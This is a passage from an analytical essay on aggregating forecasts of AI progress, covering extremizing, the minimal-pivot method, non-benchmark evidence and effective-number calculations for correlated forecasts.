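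They also work out how far to go. First, convert each probability to a probit score, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that much of the curve below it. A probability of 50% has a score of 0, and 70% has a score of 0.52. Then average the scores, multiply by a factor and convert back. Suppose each of N forecasters uses a share δ of all the information that determines the outcome, any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common, and together they use a share δ′. The factor is then typically:

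[N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)] × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

The part in square brackets is the effective-number formula, with overlap in information where error correlation used to be. The square root adds a further push when the group knows much more than any one member. Here are the results for two forecasters who both say 70%, if each uses 30% of the information:

| Overlap λ | Factor | Combined probability |
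|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical evidence) | 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0 (separate evidence) | 2.6 | 92% |

The ideal extremizing factor for any one question can be far from the typical one. Still, Satopää and colleagues show that, unless the problem is trivial, slight extremizing is more likely to improve the average probit score than to worsen it.

Extremizing usually means moving a forecast away from 50%, but Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, point out that this is right only if 50% is the base rate, the probability one would give without specific evidence. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters must have seen signs of rain. If they saw different signs, the combined forecast should rise above 30%, even though that brings it closer to 50%.

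The same idea works for dates. The reader moves the forecasters' average further away from the date she would have given without their evidence. But people disagree by decades about that starting date for AGI, so they may not agree on which direction to move the average.

Extremizing is also risky when the forecasters share an error. If Asha and Ben both give a milestone a 70% chance because of the same inflated benchmark score, a reader who assumes they have separate evidence will raise the probability to 92% and be less accurate than if she had kept it at 70%. Many AI forecasts rely on METR's series and a few companies' figures, so most groups of these forecasts probably need little extremizing.

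### Asking forecasters what the others will say

A simple average of forecasts can give too much weight to evidence that everyone has seen. Suppose five people estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. All of them see the same 10 flips, and each also sees 10 flips that nobody else does. Each person sensibly gives the shared flips half the weight, so the average does too. But the group has seen 60 different flips, so the 10 shared ones should get only a sixth of the weight. With 100 people, they should get about 1%, but the average would still give them half.

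In Satopää's analysis in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), an average of forecasts gives shared evidence exactly the right weight and private evidence too little. He therefore thinks it is misleading to say that an average counts shared evidence too many times. Suppose one doctor sees only a patient's scan, another sees only the blood test, and both say there is a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Someone who had seen both results would be more than 90% confident, but any average of the two forecasts is 90%.

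The two descriptions are compatible. In a group of five, averaging gives each person's private evidence a fifth of the influence it should have, so shared evidence is five times too strong by comparison. Satopää adds that averages work well when people have little private evidence to lose. For example, 787 people who had all looked at the same ox at a country fair in 1906 guessed its weight. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

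A reader can't separate shared evidence from private evidence using the forecasts alone. To solve this, Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), also ask each person to predict the average of everyone else's forecasts.

To see why this helps, suppose a large group is forecasting when AI will reach some milestone. Everyone has seen a chart that points to 2030. Each person also has equally strong private evidence, which on average points to 2034. They give both equal weight, so the average forecast is 2032.

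Each person then guesses what the others will forecast. She knows that they have seen the chart and will give it half the weight. She hasn't seen their private evidence, so her best guess is that it points to the same date as her own forecast, which is 2032 on average. Her guess for the others is therefore halfway between the chart's 2030 and her own forecast, or 2031 on average. People expect the others to be closer to the chart than they are themselves, and the one-year gap between the average forecast and the average guess shows that the private evidence points to a later date than the chart does.

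Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds this gap to the average forecast:

2 × (average forecast) − (average guess about others) = 2 × 2032 − 2031 = 2033

This is closer to 2034, roughly the forecast a large group would reach if it pooled everything it knew. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding the gap twice, which gives exactly 2034 in this example. He proves that, for a large crowd in this kind of model, twice the gap is the largest correction that is never expected to do worse than the simple average.

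Rilling compared the methods on data from 12 experiments, in which people estimated things like the calories in a meal or the winners of basketball games. The minimal pivot beat the simple average in all 12. For the calorie estimates, it reduced the typical error from 419 to 399. In one set of coin experiments, the error fell from 7.5 percentage points to 5.3, while for one round of basketball games the gain was tiny. Rilling's own version was the best of the seven methods in eight of the experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), however, describes later studies' improvements as mild.

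In a supplement to their paper, Palley and Soll note that the minimal pivot helped most when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50%. Extremizing should help most when the true probability is close to 0% or 100%, so the two corrections suit different questions.

An AI survey could easily add Palley and Soll's question, but respondents must answer before they see one another's forecasts, and anyone who looks up the Metaculus median may report that as their guess. The private evidence also has to differ from person to person. In the coin experiment where all the better-informed people had seen the same extra flips, the minimal pivot reduced the error only from 9.3 points to 8.5, and Rilling's guarantee doesn't cover that case. If nobody has private evidence, the average forecast and the average guess should be the same, so the pivot changes nothing, however wrong the chart is.

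### Evidence beyond public benchmarks

Combining forecasts cannot supply evidence that none of the forecasters had. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect indicators instead of looking for one definitive measure. They also suggest involving econometricians, historians of technology and others who might question current forecasters' assumptions. Five kinds of evidence look promising because they don't depend directly on benchmark scores.

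Controlled trials of developer productivity measure how long real work takes with and without AI. In METR's trial, for example, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%. A loophole in a benchmark can't make a developer faster, so errors in such trials should be largely unrelated to errors in METR's time horizons. But METR produces both measurements, so a forecaster who accepts its judgement on each is relying on METR twice. Trials run by other groups would help.

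Official statistics on adoption and employment cover the whole economy instead of a few volunteers, and the agencies that produce them have no AI product to sell. But they are weak evidence of what AI can do. A firm that uses a chatbot once a week may count as an adopter just like one that has handed most of its programming to AI. Employment also depends on interest rates and many other factors, and it could take years to respond to a new capability. Managers may also buy AI tools or stop hiring because of what AI companies announce. A fall in hiring would then partly reflect the announcements, and a forecaster who cited both would be counting the announcements twice.

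Revenue measures what customers will pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached a combined $30.4 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but this figure multiplies a single month by 12, so it isn't comparable with a year's audited accounts. If annualised revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, the companies would have taken in about $16 billion during 2025. Auditors can check that the money arrived, but not whether customers were right to spend it, and some may have bought a model because it topped a benchmark.

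Government tests that aren't public are harder to train for. An error in a public benchmark won't necessarily affect AISI's cyber tests, which gave the doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026. But AISI's evidence is still linked to other sources, because AISI needs companies to give it access to unreleased models and uses the same measure as METR, human working time. Outsiders also can't check the tests for faulty tasks themselves, because the tests are secret.

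Data on chips and electricity measure the inputs to AI rather than its capabilities. The Metaculus tournament showed that forecasts of computing power and of benchmarks can err in opposite directions. Orders for chips and plans for power stations are less independent than they look, because companies base them partly on their own forecasts. Chips already delivered and electricity already used are better evidence, although they don't show how much each chip will add to AI's capabilities.

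### How many forecasts are five forecasts worth?

To see how these judgements translate into an effective number, take five of the ten forecasts whose inputs were traced earlier: those of the METR researcher, Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, the September 2026 paper and Ege Erdil. They predict different events, so it makes no sense to average their dates. But each will turn out to be too early or too late for its own event, and those errors may be related. Suppose for now that all five are equally accurate, and that their errors have these correlations:

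| | Anthropic | AI Futures Project | September paper | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR researcher | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Anthropic | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| AI Futures Project | | | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| September paper | | | | 0.1 |

These numbers are guesses based on how much the forecasts have in common. The METR researcher and Anthropic extend the same series, so that pair gets 0.8. The AI Futures Project uses that series in only one of its three methods. The September paper relies on figures from AI companies, as the AI Futures Project does, and shares an author with Anthropic's forecast. Erdil trusts benchmarks much less than the others do, but a war or a long chip shortage could still make all five forecasts too early.

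The ten correlations average 0.35. The effective number is therefore 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.35), or about 2.1.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It uses two versions of a sixth forecaster, both imaginary. One extends METR's curve and has a correlation of 0.8 with the METR researcher and Anthropic, 0.5 with the AI Futures Project, 0.4 with the September paper and 0.1 with Erdil. The other uses payroll records and has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the five real forecasters.

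| Assumption | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| All correlations half as large | 0.18 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 between any two forecasts other than Erdil's | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 between Erdil and each of the others | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's forecast left out | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| A sixth forecast that extends METR's curve | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| A sixth forecast from payroll records | 0.27 | 2.6 |

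The third row shows what would happen if everyone except Erdil were wrong in the same way about how well test results carry over to ordinary work. Even in the most favourable case in the table, five forecasts are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

Leaving out Anthropic's forecast raises the effective number slightly, and adding another forecast based on METR's curve lowers it, because a plain average lets the largest group's shared error dominate. With the best possible weights, an extra forecast could never lower the effective number. Under the original assumptions, those weights would be about 36% for Erdil, 24% each for the METR researcher and the September paper, 15% for the AI Futures Project and zero for Anthropic, and the effective number would be 2.3. Anthropic's zero weight would change with a small change in the assumed correlations, and it doesn't mean that the forecast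 is bad.

Erdil's large weight also depends on the assumption that he is as accurate as the others. If his typical error were twice as large as theirs, a plain average of all five forecasts would be worth about 1.6 forecasts of the others' quality, almost exactly the same as an average of the other four.
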